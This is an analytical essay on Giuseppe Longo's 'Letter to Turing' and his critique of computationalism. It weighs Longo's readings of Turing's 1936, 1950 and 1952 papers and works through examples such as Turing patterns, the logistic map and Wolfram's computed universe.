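# Giuseppe Longo's "Letter to Turing" and its case against the digital view of mind, nature and knowledge

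## What is the "Letter to Turing", and who has taken it up?

The "Letter to Turing" is an essay by the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Longo, written as a personal letter to Alan Turing (1912–1954), the English mathematician whose work in the 1930s laid the theoretical foundations of the digital computer. Longo wrote it in 2015 and published it in English in 2019. He goes through Turing's main papers, admires them, and then complains about what others have since done in Turing's name.

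Longo criticizes what he sees as a single digital myth, the belief that mind, life, nature and knowledge are at bottom computation on discrete data. He finds it in several views. Some scientists hold that the brain is a digital computer, that DNA is a program that builds the organism, or that the universe is a computing machine. These views are usually called computationalism. Other people expect large enough databases to make scientific theory unnecessary.

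Longo came to the subject from computer science. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), he took his degree in mathematics at Pisa in 1971 with a thesis on the complexity of computing functions, taught logic and then computer science there, and moved in 1990 to the École Normale Supérieure in Paris as a researcher for the CNRS, the French national research organisation. Much of his work dealt with the lambda-calculus, a notation that the American logician Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s. It computes by rewriting one string of symbols as another, and it can compute exactly the same functions as Turing's machines. His books then moved from computing to the natural sciences. *Giuseppe Longo*, a biographical note from the publisher Urbanomic, lists one from 1991 with Andrea Asperti on the mathematics of programming languages, then one with Francis Bailly on mathematics and the natural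 sciences, and then one with Maël Montévil on organisms. From 2013 to 2019 he also held a post at the medical school of Tufts University in Boston.

An anecdote in the letter illustrates the turn to biology. Around 2000 a biologist told Longo that he was studying how embryos take shape, following an English mathematician named Alan Turing, and asked whether Longo had heard of him. The biologist knew nothing of Turing's logic. Longo (2021) admits in *Da Giuseppe Longo ad Alan Turing*, the Italian version of the letter, that he himself knew only the title of Turing's biological paper.

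That Italian version is dated Ventotene, 23 July 2015, and opens with Longo saying he is pleased to have been invited to write to Turing, though he does not say who invited him. The invitation was most likely for *Lettres à Alan Turing*, a French collection by Atlan, Benmakhlouf and colleagues, for which the physicist Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond gathered letters to Turing from 23 writers, including Longo. Longo says the English text was invited too, but it came out four years after the date on the letter, in an issue of the journal *Theory, Culture & Society* on "Transversal Posthumanities" (humanities research that no longer puts the human being at the centre), edited by Matthew Fuller and Rosi Braidotti. A German version followed in 2020 in a yearbook of media philosophy, and the Italian one in 2021 in a volume on technology and the economy from a Swiss institute for vocational training.

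### Counting and measuring

Most of the letter's argument rests on a mathematical distinction that few readers of a cultural theory journal would know. Longo (2019) therefore explained it first in a short companion paper, *Quantifying the World and Its Webs*, and invited readers who already knew it to skip ahead.

Discrete values are separate from one another, like whole numbers or the 0 and 1 of a computer. They can be read exactly, because nothing lies between one value and the next. In a continuous system, quantities vary without gaps, as length and time do in classical physics, and a measurement always gives an interval, never a single point. A ruler, for example, shows that a pencil is between 12.3 and 12.4 centimetres long. A better instrument gives a narrower interval, and Longo assumes there is no limit in principle to how narrow it can become.

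He takes the contrast from the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann, who observed in 1854 that we compare discrete quantities by counting and continuous ones by measuring. A discrete structure has a built-in yardstick, because the distance between two elements is a number of steps. A continuous space has none, and Riemann thought we might have to look for one outside the space, in physical forces. Einstein later found it in gravitation. This is why Longo denies that digital tools are neutral. Someone who works only with a database can count the entries without asking how they were obtained, with what instrument and to what precision.

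Mathematicians can treat every point of a continuous line as isolated, but then every function on the line counts as continuous, calculus no longer works, and little of interest remains. Longo therefore defines a discrete structure as one in which the isolation of the points is "natural", meaning that it works for the intended application, typically in physics. This criterion shows which mathematics has served physics well, but not that the world itself is continuous. Longo seems aware of this, since he writes that "so far" we understand causes only through continuous interactions, and that we may do better one day.

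The interval matters because differences within it, too small to measure, can grow until they are large and visible. In the 1890s the French mathematician Henri Poincaré showed that this can happen even in very simple systems governed by exact laws. Because of this sensitivity to initial conditions, a process can follow strict laws and still be unpredictable. A digital computer starts from exact digits, so restarting even the wildest simulation of turbulence reproduces it digit for digit. Longo calls such a repetition "physically absurd", since no real river repeats itself this way.

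The remaining pair of terms is software, a set of rules for replacing signs with other signs, and hardware, the physical thing that carries the signs. When a computer screen shows a stone falling, the program is only replacing digits, and the pixels change accordingly. The electricity in the hardware flows continuously, and engineers work to keep it steady enough to give clean 0s and 1s, so that the programmer can forget about it. Longo credits Turing with this separation of software from hardware and finds it as radical as Descartes' division between mind and body. In his view, people who call the brain a digital computer adopt that dualism without noticing.

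From this he draws the letter's central distinction, between imitation and model. An imitation produces outputs that an observer cannot tell from the original, with no claim about how the original works, while a model proposes what causes a phenomenon so that we can understand it. The simulated stone may be an excellent imitation. Longo does not object to using such simulations as tools, and he grants that most contemporary science would not exist without computational modelling and databases.

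### The letter from beginning to end

Longo starts with Turing's 1936 paper. The German mathematician David Hilbert had hoped to secure mathematics by reducing proof to mechanical rules. Turing imagined a person who follows such rules blindly, writing symbols in the squares of a child's arithmetic book, and then defined a function that no such procedure can compute. Longo values this result because it is negative. Poincaré had shown that exact laws do not guarantee prediction, and the logician Kurt Gödel had shown that formal systems containing arithmetic leave some statements undecided. Each of these negative results opened a new field. Longo asks who today would dare to request several million for a project that aims to prove that something cannot be done.

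Longo next discusses Turing's 1950 paper, which describes the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and must tell which is which. The "Turing test" comes from this game. Longo reads it as a game of deception with no theory of the brain behind it, and points to a remark in which Turing denies that the nervous system is a discrete state machine, Turing's term for a machine that jumps between clearly separate states. Longo then turns to the 1952 paper, which explains how chemicals that react and spread can turn a uniform tissue into a patterned one. He considers this a true model, and calls it "hardware without software" because the pattern needs no program to specify it.

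Longo then devotes an interlude to Alexander Grothendieck (1928–2014), a stateless mathematician who worked in France and rebuilt large parts of geometry. In the early 1970s, at the height of his fame, Grothendieck resigned his post and broke with the academic world, which he thought was compromised by military money and careless about the environment. Longo compares this "scientific suicide" with Turing's death. He sees in both men a child's direct gaze and a refusal to compromise, which in Grothendieck's case he traces to a father who fought in one European revolution after another and died in a German concentration camp in 1942.

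The pages on Grothendieck are the most personal in the letter, but they also make a mathematical point. Grothendieck invented structures, among them the topos, that let mathematicians pass between the discrete and the continuous. From the 1970s on, a number of logicians, including Longo, used them to give the lambda-calculus a geometrical meaning. Longo's admiration for this work fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the letter, where he criticizes computationalists for failing to respect the border between discrete and continuous. A connection between two kinds of mathematics is no evidence that a brain is a computer, but it does mean that the discrete and the continuous are less separate than some of Longo's sentences suggest.

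In the last part, Longo tells Turing about computer networks, which he both welcomes and worries about. Borrowing from the physics of systems in which each particle is affected by the average of all the others, he suggests that people with very many neighbours may themselves become average. His example is the impact factor, which scores journals by citations in the two years after an article appears, whereas inventions like Turing's took ten to thirty years to find readers. He then turns to the computationalists proper, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram on the universe and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin on life. He also disputes the claim that big data makes theory obsolete, citing a theorem-based argument he made with the computer scientist Cristian Calude.

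### Writing to someone who cannot reply

The letter begins "Dear Alan", and Longo uses the intimate "you" throughout. He justifies this by saying that Turing is personally present in his papers. He calls Gödel's 1931 article an untouchable "diamond" and compares Turing's 1936 article to a friendly chat that guides the reader. Longo also argues that Turing thought by putting himself inside what he studied, as Archimedes did when he pictured himself as a body in water and Einstein did when he pictured himself riding a light wave. In Longo's account, Turing imagined himself as a machine in 1936, and in 1950 he lived out the question of being man, woman or machine.

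The letter form works well for explanation. Turing died in 1954, so Longo has to tell him what a network is and why anyone counts citations, and lay readers learn this too. The form also lets Longo use Turing's authority against anyone who invokes him for the view that everything computes, since the quickest reply is to quote Turing himself.

Longo is harsher on his opponents. He calls people who treat the class of computable functions as an absolute "mystics" (*mistici*), and the wish to find computation everywhere "madness" (*follia*). He reports that Wolfram and Chaitin regret that Turing failed to see how far his machine reached, and tells Turing that this is "a real offence to you". The companion paper also uses some heated language, referring to the "nightmare" of exact knowledge and to a "final solution" of scientific problems.

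Taking offence out of loyalty to Turing doesn't settle anything about physics, though. Whether Turing believed that the universe computes is a separate question from whether it does. A reader could accept everything Longo writes about Turing's beliefs and still agree with Wolfram that the universe computes. Longo gives arguments on both questions, but because the letter is addressed to Turing, readers can easily mistake a point about Turing's opinions for a point about the world.

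The other drawback of the letter form is that it lets Longo say what Turing thought with less evidence than a referee would ask for in an ordinary article. He writes that Turing, who had proved the limits of formal systems, surely could not have liked the idea of chromosomes as a complete description of the organism. He is convinced that Turing liked the theorem of Frank Ramsey's on which the big-data argument partly depends. He believes that by 1950 Turing already felt the police might ask him at any moment whether he was a man or a woman. Some of this may be right. Longo has a little testimony for the first claim, a report by the logician Robin Gandy that Turing disliked Julian Huxley's approach to evolution.

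### Reception, and a second version

The letter has received little attention. *Le Monde* reviewed the French collection. *The Organism Is a Theory* (Longo and Nocek, 2025), a book of Longo's essays and conversations with the philosopher Adam Nocek, reprints the English text as a chapter. Nocek remarks there that Turing's papers of 1950 and 1952 kept returning in their four days of talk like "a kind of refrain". *Theory, Culture & Society* invited Longo back to contribute to an issue on the discrete and the continuous, for which he wrote a further paper (Longo, 2026). In March 2026 a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, abathologist, posted the letter's opening and its attack on "the end of theories", but two hours later the only comment was the poster's own.

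Published criticism of the letter is scarce, and the people it attacks do not seem to have answered. This may be partly because it appeared in journals of cultural theory and media philosophy, which few physicists or computer scientists read. The lack of rebuttals is therefore only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

The closest thing to a critical reading comes from Longo himself, who rewrote the letter as an ordinary article for a cognitive science journal with Jean Lassègue, a CNRS philosopher who also wrote for the French collection. *Actualité de Turing* (Longo and Lassègue, 2020) replaces the letter's "you" with "Turing" and "he", and drops the interlude on Grothendieck. It also turns the offence to Turing into a quasi-legal charge of *captation d'héritage*, which means obtaining someone's estate by improper means.

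Writing in the third person did not make Longo and Lassègue gentler. They kept the word "mystics", softened "madness" only to "frenzy", and added a passage comparing the computationalists' trust in formal signs to religious literalism "from the Bible Belt to Daesh". They also applied the argument to politics. Enthusiasts for blockchains, shared digital ledgers with no central authority, hope to do without courts and central banks. But programs have bugs, and Turing knew that no automatic procedure can fully verify every program. Somebody must then decide how to fix them, and no democratic body has given that person the power to do so.

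The article is more guarded than the letter, however, about Turing's own thinking. Longo had told Turing outright what his theory of biological form refuted, but he and Lassègue grant that one can only conjecture about what Turing thought. They also concede that the 1950 paper superimposes two contradictory theses, that a discrete model can describe the mind and that it cannot. Longo had pressed only the second in the letter.

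## Does Longo read Turing correctly?

Longo divides Turing's scientific life in two. Before the war Turing works with discrete symbols, and in 1952 he turns to continuous physics. Longo reads the 1950 paper on the imitation game as showing Turing about to make this change. On this account, Turing never thought the brain was a digital computer, and people who cite him for that view have misread him. Turing's papers support Longo fairly well on the calculating machine and on biological form, but much less well on the imitation game, which matters most for Longo's quarrel with computationalism.

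### The human computer of 1936

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations. What Turing's human computer writes, and where he looks next, depends only on the symbol in front of him and his "state of mind". Longo stresses that the comparison starts with a man, who makes himself a machine and then shows from the inside what such a machine cannot do.

Turing showed this with a diagonal argument. Suppose we had a list of all the machines that print an endless row of 0s and 1s. We could then build a new row that differs from the first machine's row in the first digit, from the second machine's row in the second digit, and so on. The new row differs from every row on the list, so no machine prints it. Yet the recipe looks mechanical, so some step in it must be beyond a machine. That step is making the list, because although a machine can write out every possible set of instructions,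 no machine can reliably determine which of them will go on printing digits forever and which will get stuck.

Longo is right that this is a result about limits. Turrini, in *Abitare l'incomputabile*, agrees that the early work did not imply a mechanical mind, and adds that Turing came to the problem of mechanising thought only later. But Turing also claimed in 1936 that his machines can compute every number we would naturally call computable, and his analysis of the person with the arithmetic book supports this claim. So Turing did propose a discrete account of one mental activity, calculating by rule. Longo himself, in a 2002 essay, *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"*, described the 1936 machine as modelling the act of calculating thought.

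### The nervous system and the differential analyser

Longo says he hesitated to read Turing's 1950 paper. He feared it would repeat a crude idea from the 1920s, when researchers measured the electrical discharges of neurons and took them for 1s and 0s. He was relieved that Turing wrote that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", and he tells Turing that this is exactly the opposite of what people usually take from the paper.

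The remark comes from a list of nine objections to thinking machines that Turing (1950) answers in *Computing machinery and intelligence*. According to the seventh, the nervous system is not a discrete state machine, because a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. The objector concludes that we cannot expect a discrete state machine to mimic the nervous system. Turing accepts the premise about the nervous system but rejects this conclusion.

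Turing answers with the example of a simpler continuous system, the differential analyser, a calculating machine that did not work in discrete steps. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would type if asked for the value of π (about 3.1416), but it could give the right sort of answer. Turing suggests that it choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 5, 15, 55, 19 and 6 per cent. An interrogator who sees only typed answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Turing thinks the same holds for the brain, as long as everyone keeps to the rules of the game.

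Longo quotes the objection in the letter without giving this answer beside it, although he knew the answer well. In a 2002 essay he had called it Turing's central hypothesis and argued that it fails, because restarting both systems would reveal which one is digital. He also wrote there that Turing tries to show "the undetectability of a functional imitation" of the brain by his machine. Longo treats Turing as a careful opponent in that essay but as an ally in the letter, and nothing in the 1950 paper explains the change.

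The answer does help Longo in another way. A computer that picks plausible values of π at random matches the outputs of a differential analyser without modelling what causes them, which is just what Longo means by imitation. He made this point in 2002, and it is a good one. Turing claims that a digital machine could pass for a brain in conversation, and his answer doesn't require the two to work alike.

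Turing's denial is also weaker than it sounds out of context. Earlier in the paper he writes that strictly speaking there are no discrete state machines, since "everything really moves continuously". A light switch has positions between on and off, but we ignore them for convenience. In a neuron, small differences may matter too much to ignore. So Turing does draw a real contrast, but it concerns which systems we can usefully treat as discrete.

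### Man, woman and machine

In the first version of the game, a man and a woman answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator about who is who, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks what happens when a machine takes the man's place. Longo concludes that the machine has to pass for a woman, and he uses this to explain a wrong sum in Turing's sample dialogue. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds gets the answer 105621 instead of 105721. Longo says, with heavy irony, that this is because the machine must imitate a woman and women, as everyone knows, are not so good at mathematics. He adds that a French translation corrected the mistake.

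Turing explains such mistakes later in the paper, without reference to women. He considers the objection that the interrogator could unmask the machine by setting it arithmetic, because it would be too accurate, and replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. The 30-second pause fits this explanation, since he remarks elsewhere that slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine.

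Turing also changes the players between versions of the game. In one version, a digital computer imitates another machine. In another, the computer takes the deceiver's part and a man takes the woman's. Just after describing this version, Turing predicts that by the end of the century an average interrogator will have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Longo restates this as a 30 per cent chance that the machine will pass for a woman, which Turing does not say.

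Longo's biographical reading is harder to test. He thinks the question "man or woman?" reflects Turing's fear of the police at a time when English law punished homosexual acts. Longo and Lassègue go further and treat the game as camouflage, since a player behind a teleprinter can keep his sexuality private. They write that it is as if Turing had already imagined in 1950 the police questioning he would face in 1952.

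They offer no letter or recollection of Turing's in support. The police in 1952 wanted to know what Turing had done and with whom, and nobody doubted his sex. Longo's own portrait also fits the theory badly, since he describes Turing as so innocent that he went to the police about a petty theft and almost denounced himself. A man in Turing's position may well have thought about concealment, and some of this may have influenced the game. But Turing gives a simpler reason for hiding the players, which is that he wanted to separate a person's intellectual abilities from the physical ones.

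Longo and Lassègue also argue on logical grounds that the conditions of the game prevent it from reaching its goal. The machine succeeds only if the interrogator cannot tell the players apart, and readers have to put themselves in the interrogator's place to see what success would be like. But to follow the description, readers must keep in mind which player is the man, which the woman and which the machine. So they both can and cannot tell the players apart. Longo and Lassègue compare this with 1936, when Turing stayed strictly within calculation and found something that cannot be calculated.

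The argument is ingenious, but it confuses two ways of knowing. Readers know who the players are because Turing has told them, while the interrogator has to work it out from the typed answers. Someone watching a card trick from backstage is in the same position as the reader, and the trick still works on the audience. Somebody has to know the right answer anyway in order to count the interrogator's mistakes. The comparison with 1936 is therefore only an analogy, because Turing had a proof in 1936.

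### How two chemicals make a pattern

Longo uses Turing's 1952 paper as his example of a true model, and his reading is better supported here. In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, Turing (1952) asks how an early embryo, which is close to a perfect sphere, can develop into an animal that isn't spherical, such as a horse. If the same chemistry acts on all sides of the embryo, it should stay a sphere. Turing's solution is that no embryo is perfectly symmetrical, and that under some conditions tiny irregularities grow. Surprisingly, diffusion can make them grow, even though it normally evens out differences in concentration.

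A small made-up case shows how. Take two chemicals in a long strip of tissue, each with a steady level at which nothing changes. Let u be the amount by which the first chemical exceeds its steady level at some point, and v the same for the second. Suppose that the reactions change them at these rates:

rate of change of u = 1u − 1v

rate of change of v = 2u − 1.5v

The first chemical promotes itself (a = 1) and the second (c = 2), while the second inhibits the first (b = −1) and itself (d = −1.5). By a standard result, small disturbances die out without diffusion if a + d is negative and ad − bc is positive. Here a + d = −0.5 and ad − bc = −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, so the tissue returns to its uniform state.

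We can treat any small irregularity along the strip as a sum of waves. When the chemicals spread, diffusion flattens short waves faster than long ones. For a wave with q = (2π ÷ wavelength)², we include this effect by subtracting q times the first chemical's diffusion rate from a, and q times the second's from d. This makes a + d more negative, so the outcome depends on ad − bc with these new values of a and d.

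If both chemicals diffuse at rate 1, then

ad − bc = (1 − q)(−1.5 − q) + 2 = q² + 0.5q + 0.5

This is positive for every wave, so every irregularity fades. If the first chemical diffuses at rate 1 and the second at rate 10, then

ad − bc = (1 − q)(−1.5 − 10q) + 2 = 10q² − 8.5q + 0.5

At q = 0.4 this comes to 1.6 − 3.4 + 0.5 = −1.3. It is negative for all q between about 0.06 and 0.79, which corresponds to wavelengths between about 7 and 25 units. Waves of those lengths grow, and the uniform tissue breaks up into peaks and troughs.

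The reactions are the same in both cases, and only the rate at which the chemicals spread differs. Where there is slightly too much of the first chemical, it makes more of itself and more of the second, which would normally hold it back. But the second chemical now drifts away ten times as fast, so it suppresses the first in the neighbouring tissue instead, and the peak keeps growing. *Do Turing Patterns Provide a Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis?*, an introduction to Turing's paper, gives the modern name for this, diffusion-driven instability. The calculation covers only the start of the process. Turing points out that this growth must eventually stop, because the simple equations cease to hold.

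Turing's first example is even smaller, with only two neighbouring cells. The second chemical passes between them nine times as readily as the first. One cell starts with slightly more of both chemicals, 1.06 and 1.02 units against 0.94 and 0.98 in the other. Reactions add the chemicals to that cell at rates of 0.18 and 0.22, while diffusion removes them at only 0.06 and 0.18, so the difference between the cells grows.

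None of this needs a list of instructions, so Longo's phrase "hardware without software" is fair. Turing also proposes a cause, which later experiments could support or undermine. *Turing's Mathematical Theory of Morphogenesis*, an essay on the mathematics website Gonit Sora, says that researchers have produced such patterns in chemical reactions and found some evidence of them in living things. It adds that they have not definitively proved that the chemicals in embryos interact as Turing proposed.

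The division between Turing's discrete and continuous work is less clean than Longo makes it, though. Turing gives two versions of the model, one for continuous tissue and one for separate cells, and much of the paper concerns a ring of separate cells. He also lists chance fluctuations in the number of reacting molecules, which is a discrete quantity, among the irregularities that start a pattern.

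### What "falsification" means

Turing calls his model of the embryo "a falsification". Longo finds the word strange, and says that the model falsifies the idea that an organism needs a program to give it its form. Longo and Lassègue repeat this reading and add that the word was still uncommon at the time. They evidently mean "falsification" in the sense that the philosopher Karl Popper made famous, in which evidence falsifies a theory by showing it to be wrong.

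Turing's sentence does not allow this. He writes that the model "will be a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification", and hopes that the features he has kept are the most important ones. The model falsifies the embryo by leaving things out.

Longo could drop the word and keep most of his point, since the calculation shows that a pattern can form without a plan. But that is weaker than showing that organisms have no plan. Turing's stated purpose was to find a mechanism by which genes "may determine the anatomical structure" of an organism. He presumes that genes act as catalysts, which set the speed of reactions. This is a smaller role than a program would have, but Turing does not argue against the view that genes have a larger one.

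### Did Turing think a computer could model a brain?

Longo's case depends on Turing keeping imitation and model apart when he thought about brains. Two texts outside the three papers count against this. In the 1940s, while designing a computer called the ACE, Turing wrote to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby that he was more interested in making models of the brain's action than in practical computing. He thought this would work even if the brain learns by growing new connections, because the machine could represent those changes in its stored data while its own wiring stayed the same. Turing was describing what Longo's 2002 essay calls a simulation, a program that carries out a theory of how something works, as distinct from an imitation.

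The second text is a BBC radio talk of May 1951, in which Turing argued that if real brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed digital computer will behave like a brain. He added that the brain's behaviour would have to be predictable by calculation, at least in principle, and mentioned the physicist Arthur Eddington's view that quantum mechanics rules this out. The date of the talk is a problem for Longo, because Turing was still defending the digital computer only six months before the Royal Society received his paper on biological form, in November 1951, and that paper supposedly shows him leaving the digital computer behind.

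Historians and other readers disagree about how seriously to take Turing's 1950 paper. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*, thinks Turing was having fun, and quotes the English professor Sarah Dillon, who says he "was kidding quite a lot of the time". An article in the magazine Mètode supports Longo's separate point that Turing defines machine intelligence without reference to the structure of the brain.

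Bernardo Gonçalves, who has studied Turing's disputes with his contemporaries, takes Turing more seriously than Longo does. Gonçalves (2022) places Turing in the modern tradition of explaining human beings mechanically, and sees his irony as a response to conservatives who attacked him in public. In a later paper, Gonçalves argues that Turing "genuinely believed" in the machines he envisioned, including machines that would learn from experience as a child does. This fits the 1950 paper well, since Turing hopes there that machines will eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and suggests teaching one to understand and speak English. Longo tells Turing that the psychological parts of the paper do not interest him much, which may be why so little of this ambition appears in the letter.

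The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues in *Rethinking Turing's Test* (2013) that, for Turing, whether something is intelligent depends partly on how people respond to it. If she is right, Longo is correct that the imitation game contains no theory of the brain, but wrong to treat it as mere deception, because the interrogator's response is part of what Turing meant by intelligence.

Longo is therefore right that computationalists should not cite Turing for the claim that the brain is a discrete state machine. But Turing did claim that a digital computer could one day do the brain's intellectual work, which a reader would not expect from Longo's letter.

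## Does the gap between discrete and continuous systems show that brains and the universe are not computers?

Longo's other argument against computationalism starts from measurement and does not depend on what Turing believed. The theory of computation grew out of logic and arithmetic, and Longo points out that physical measurement "played no part" in it. A physical measurement gives only an interval, not an exact value. In a stable system this small uncertainty stays small, but in many nonlinear systems, where effects are not proportional to causes, it grows. For example, Turing wrote in 1950 that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Longo would like to call this "Turing's electron effect", since Turing described it about ten years before the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's work on what we now call the butterfly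 effect.

Turing added that discrete state machines do not behave like this. Anyone who knows such a machine's state and its inputs can predict all its later states. This reminded him of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's view that complete knowledge of every particle's position and velocity would reveal the whole future. Longo therefore calls the digital computer a Laplacian machine. In his view, nature is not a machine of this kind because it contains processes that no one can measure precisely enough to predict, and a computation soon diverges from the process it tracks.

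### An error in the fifteenth decimal

Longo illustrates the growth of errors with the logistic map, a rule simple enough to work by hand. Take a number x between 0 and 1, calculate 4x(1 − x), and do the same to the result. Starting from 0.3 gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, then 0.5376, and so on. Two starting values that differ by a thousandth soon lead to quite different numbers:

| Step | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 |
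|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

On average the gap doubles at each step, and a little trigonometry shows why. Write x as sin²(πt), with t between 0 and 1. Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(πt) cos²(πt) = sin²(2πt)

so each step simply doubles t. After 50 steps an error in t has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. An error of 10⁻¹⁵ has then reached about 1, the width of the whole range, and the starting measurement no longer tells us anything about where x is. Longo gives the same figures. Fifteen more decimals of precision would buy only another 50 steps.

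The map also shows that Turing was wrong to think that "reasonably accurate knowledge" of a discrete state machine would stay reasonably accurate for any number of steps, a mistake Longo pointed out in his 2002 essay on the imitation game. Someone who knows a computer's starting value to only ten decimals can no longer predict the map's values after about 33 steps. A computer running the logistic map is as sensitive to small differences as a physical system is, but unlike the physical system, it can start again from exactly the same digits.

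### Restarting a pendulum

A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, moves chaotically. In the 2002 essay, Longo compares one with a computer that simulates it, while an observer sees only numbers from each. At first the observer may be unable to tell them apart, because the two paths differ but neither is more realistic. The observer then asks both to start again from the same values, say 3 and 7. The computer starts from exactly 3 and 7, rounds the same way and traces the same path. Nobody can release a real pendulum at exactly 3 and 7, so after a while it takes a different path.

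Longo considers the reply that the programmer can add randomness. A machine that only produces random numbers may pass for a system as unstable as a pair of dice, since no known method tells the two apart. But many physical systems are only moderately unstable, and a good mathematician can sometimes work out the law behind their behaviour and so distinguish them from a machine producing random numbers.

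The programmer could also simulate the real equations and add small random disturbances in the second round. Longo admits that this machine might win against some systems, so he turns to turbulence. Vortices in a turbulent river hold together for much longer than statistical theories predict. A random disturbance during the calculation might break one up in a way that no real river would, and an expert would notice.

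Longo bases this last step on his experience with numerical methods and offers no proof. He also overlooks that the programmer could more easily change only the starting values, by less than anyone can measure, and leave the equations alone. Restarting a real pendulum changes its starting values in the same way. Two such runs would differ, and there would be no disturbance midway to break a vortex.

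Rounding still makes a difference. In *Réponse*, his reply to commentators, Longo (2002) explains that each rounding is a small disturbance that pushes the computer off the path it should follow. For some fairly regular systems, theorems called shadowing lemmas guarantee that a true path stays close to the computed one. They do not guarantee that every true path has a computed one close to it, and for some systems they fail altogether. Longo concludes that the computer gives only an imitation. But where the lemmas hold, they are enough for imitation, because the computed path looks like one the real system could have taken.

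### The commentators in *Intellectica*

The French journal *Intellectica* published the 2002 essay with four commentaries. Jacques Pitrat, a researcher in artificial intelligence, objected that many real programs do not run the same way every time. They interact with a changing environment or contain bugs that appear only occasionally, and a computer can also take random numbers from physical noise. Longo agreed but replied that repeatability is the goal of programming theory, which leaves such accidents out, whereas unpredictability is essential to the theory of dynamical systems. He wrote that attaching a physical source of random numbers to a computer makes it "another machine".

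This reply narrows Longo's argument considerably. Turing's 1950 paper treats a computer with a random element as a kind of digital computer. If Longo excludes such machines, his argument applies only to computers sealed off from the world, and few people who compare the brain to a computer mean that kind.

Daniel Kayser, another commentator, observed that in practice even the next step of a complex program can be unpredictable. Longo answered that a practical difficulty is different from an impossibility in principle. The physicist Mioara Mugur-Schächter asked how anyone sets up such a game and decides what to observe. Lassègue was mostly complimentary.

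In this reply, Longo also wrote that unpredictability lies at the interface between us and the world, not in the world itself. If it comes from our limited access to the world, we cannot infer from it whether the world is discrete or continuous. Longo declined to say which mathematics suits the brain best, since he was only playing Turing's game on Turing's assumptions, but he was much less cautious in the letter.

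### Wolfram's universe

Stephen Wolfram says in *Computation All the Way Down* that he is looking for the universe's "lowest level machine code". In his physics project, space is an enormous network of discrete elements that simple rules keep updating. It looks continuous, as water does, because the pieces are so small. Wolfram expects the rules to be simple because he has found that very simple programs can behave in very complicated ways. Many of these programs are what he calls computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run every step. So a computed universe could still be unpredictable to the people in it.

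The physicist Richard Feynman held a view similar to Wolfram's. Cooper (2015), in *The Machine as Data*, quotes him as saying in 1981 that "the physical world is representable in a discretized way" and that physicists would have to change the laws of physics. Cooper thinks this picture leaves too much out.

Longo objects that Wolfram has no rigorous definition of irreducibility for the two-dimensional processes he studies, and that these processes repeat exactly when restarted, which Longo considers the opposite of randomness. The first objection is a reasonable demand for clarity. The second fails because nobody can restart the universe. Even if Wolfram is right and the double pendulum is a small part of a huge computation, the air, the bearings and the experimenter's hand will be in slightly different states when someone releases it a second time, so it will take a different path. The pendulum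 would therefore fail to repeat its path in a computed universe, just as it would in a continuous one.

Longo does have a good answer to anyone who infers from the success of computer simulations that the universe is computed. A simulation can match what we observe without working the way nature does, and physicists' best-tested theories still describe space and time as continuous. Wolfram therefore needs independent evidence for his view. He has at least said, in a recorded talk quoted in *What is Computation?*, that his Principle of Computational Equivalence would be wrong if quantum systems could do more sophisticated things than simple classical programs can.

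### Are the constants of physics computable?

Longo says he has long asked believers in a computed universe, without success, whether the fundamental constants of physics are computable numbers. A number is computable if some machine can print its digits to any length. He lists the gravitational constant, the speed of light, Planck's constant and the fine-structure constant, a number without units, about 1/137, that measures the strength of electromagnetism. He thinks anyone who understands measurement would find the question absurd, and he asks it to show that computationalists don't understand measurement.

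Two of the four constants, the speed of light and Planck's constant, are computable in metric units because physicists have fixed them at exact values to define the metre and the kilogram. The fine-structure constant is a better test because its value does not depend on the units chosen. But any measurement of it gives an interval, and every interval contains infinitely many computable numbers, including all the fractions in it, and infinitely many uncomputable ones, so no experiment could tell us whether the constant is computable.

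Wolfram cannot show that the constant is computable, but Longo cannot use it to show that the universe is uncomputable either. Cooper concedes that the uncomputable number from Turing's 1936 work has no visible embodiment in nature. Gregory Chaitin goes further and doubts whether uncomputable numbers exist at all.

### Life as software

Chaitin describes life as "randomly evolving software" and proposes to "ignore bodies and metabolism and energy". Longo objects that anyone who leaves out bodies has stopped observing living things, because there is nothing left to measure.

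Chaitin leaves so much out because he wants to prove a theorem. In his book *Proving Darwin* (2012), an organism is a program that calculates a whole number, and a larger number means a fitter organism. Random mutations alter the program, and Chaitin proves that mutation and selection reach large numbers far faster than blind search. This is a real result about whether random changes can produce something new, although the setting is artificial.

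Longo could also have objected that Chaitin's model of life as software depends on something software cannot do. Comparing a mutated program with its parent requires knowing whether the new program will ever finish, and no program can determine this in every case. Chaitin therefore assumes an "oracle", an imaginary device that supplies the answer.

The idea of DNA as a program has had far more influence on working scientists. In Bartolini's *Interview with Giuseppe Longo*, Longo cites the biologist Walter Gilbert, who expected that we would one day put our genetic information on a compact disk and say, "Here is a human being, this is me!" He also cites the biologist Jacques Monod, who compared molecular interactions in the cell to the logic of a computer.

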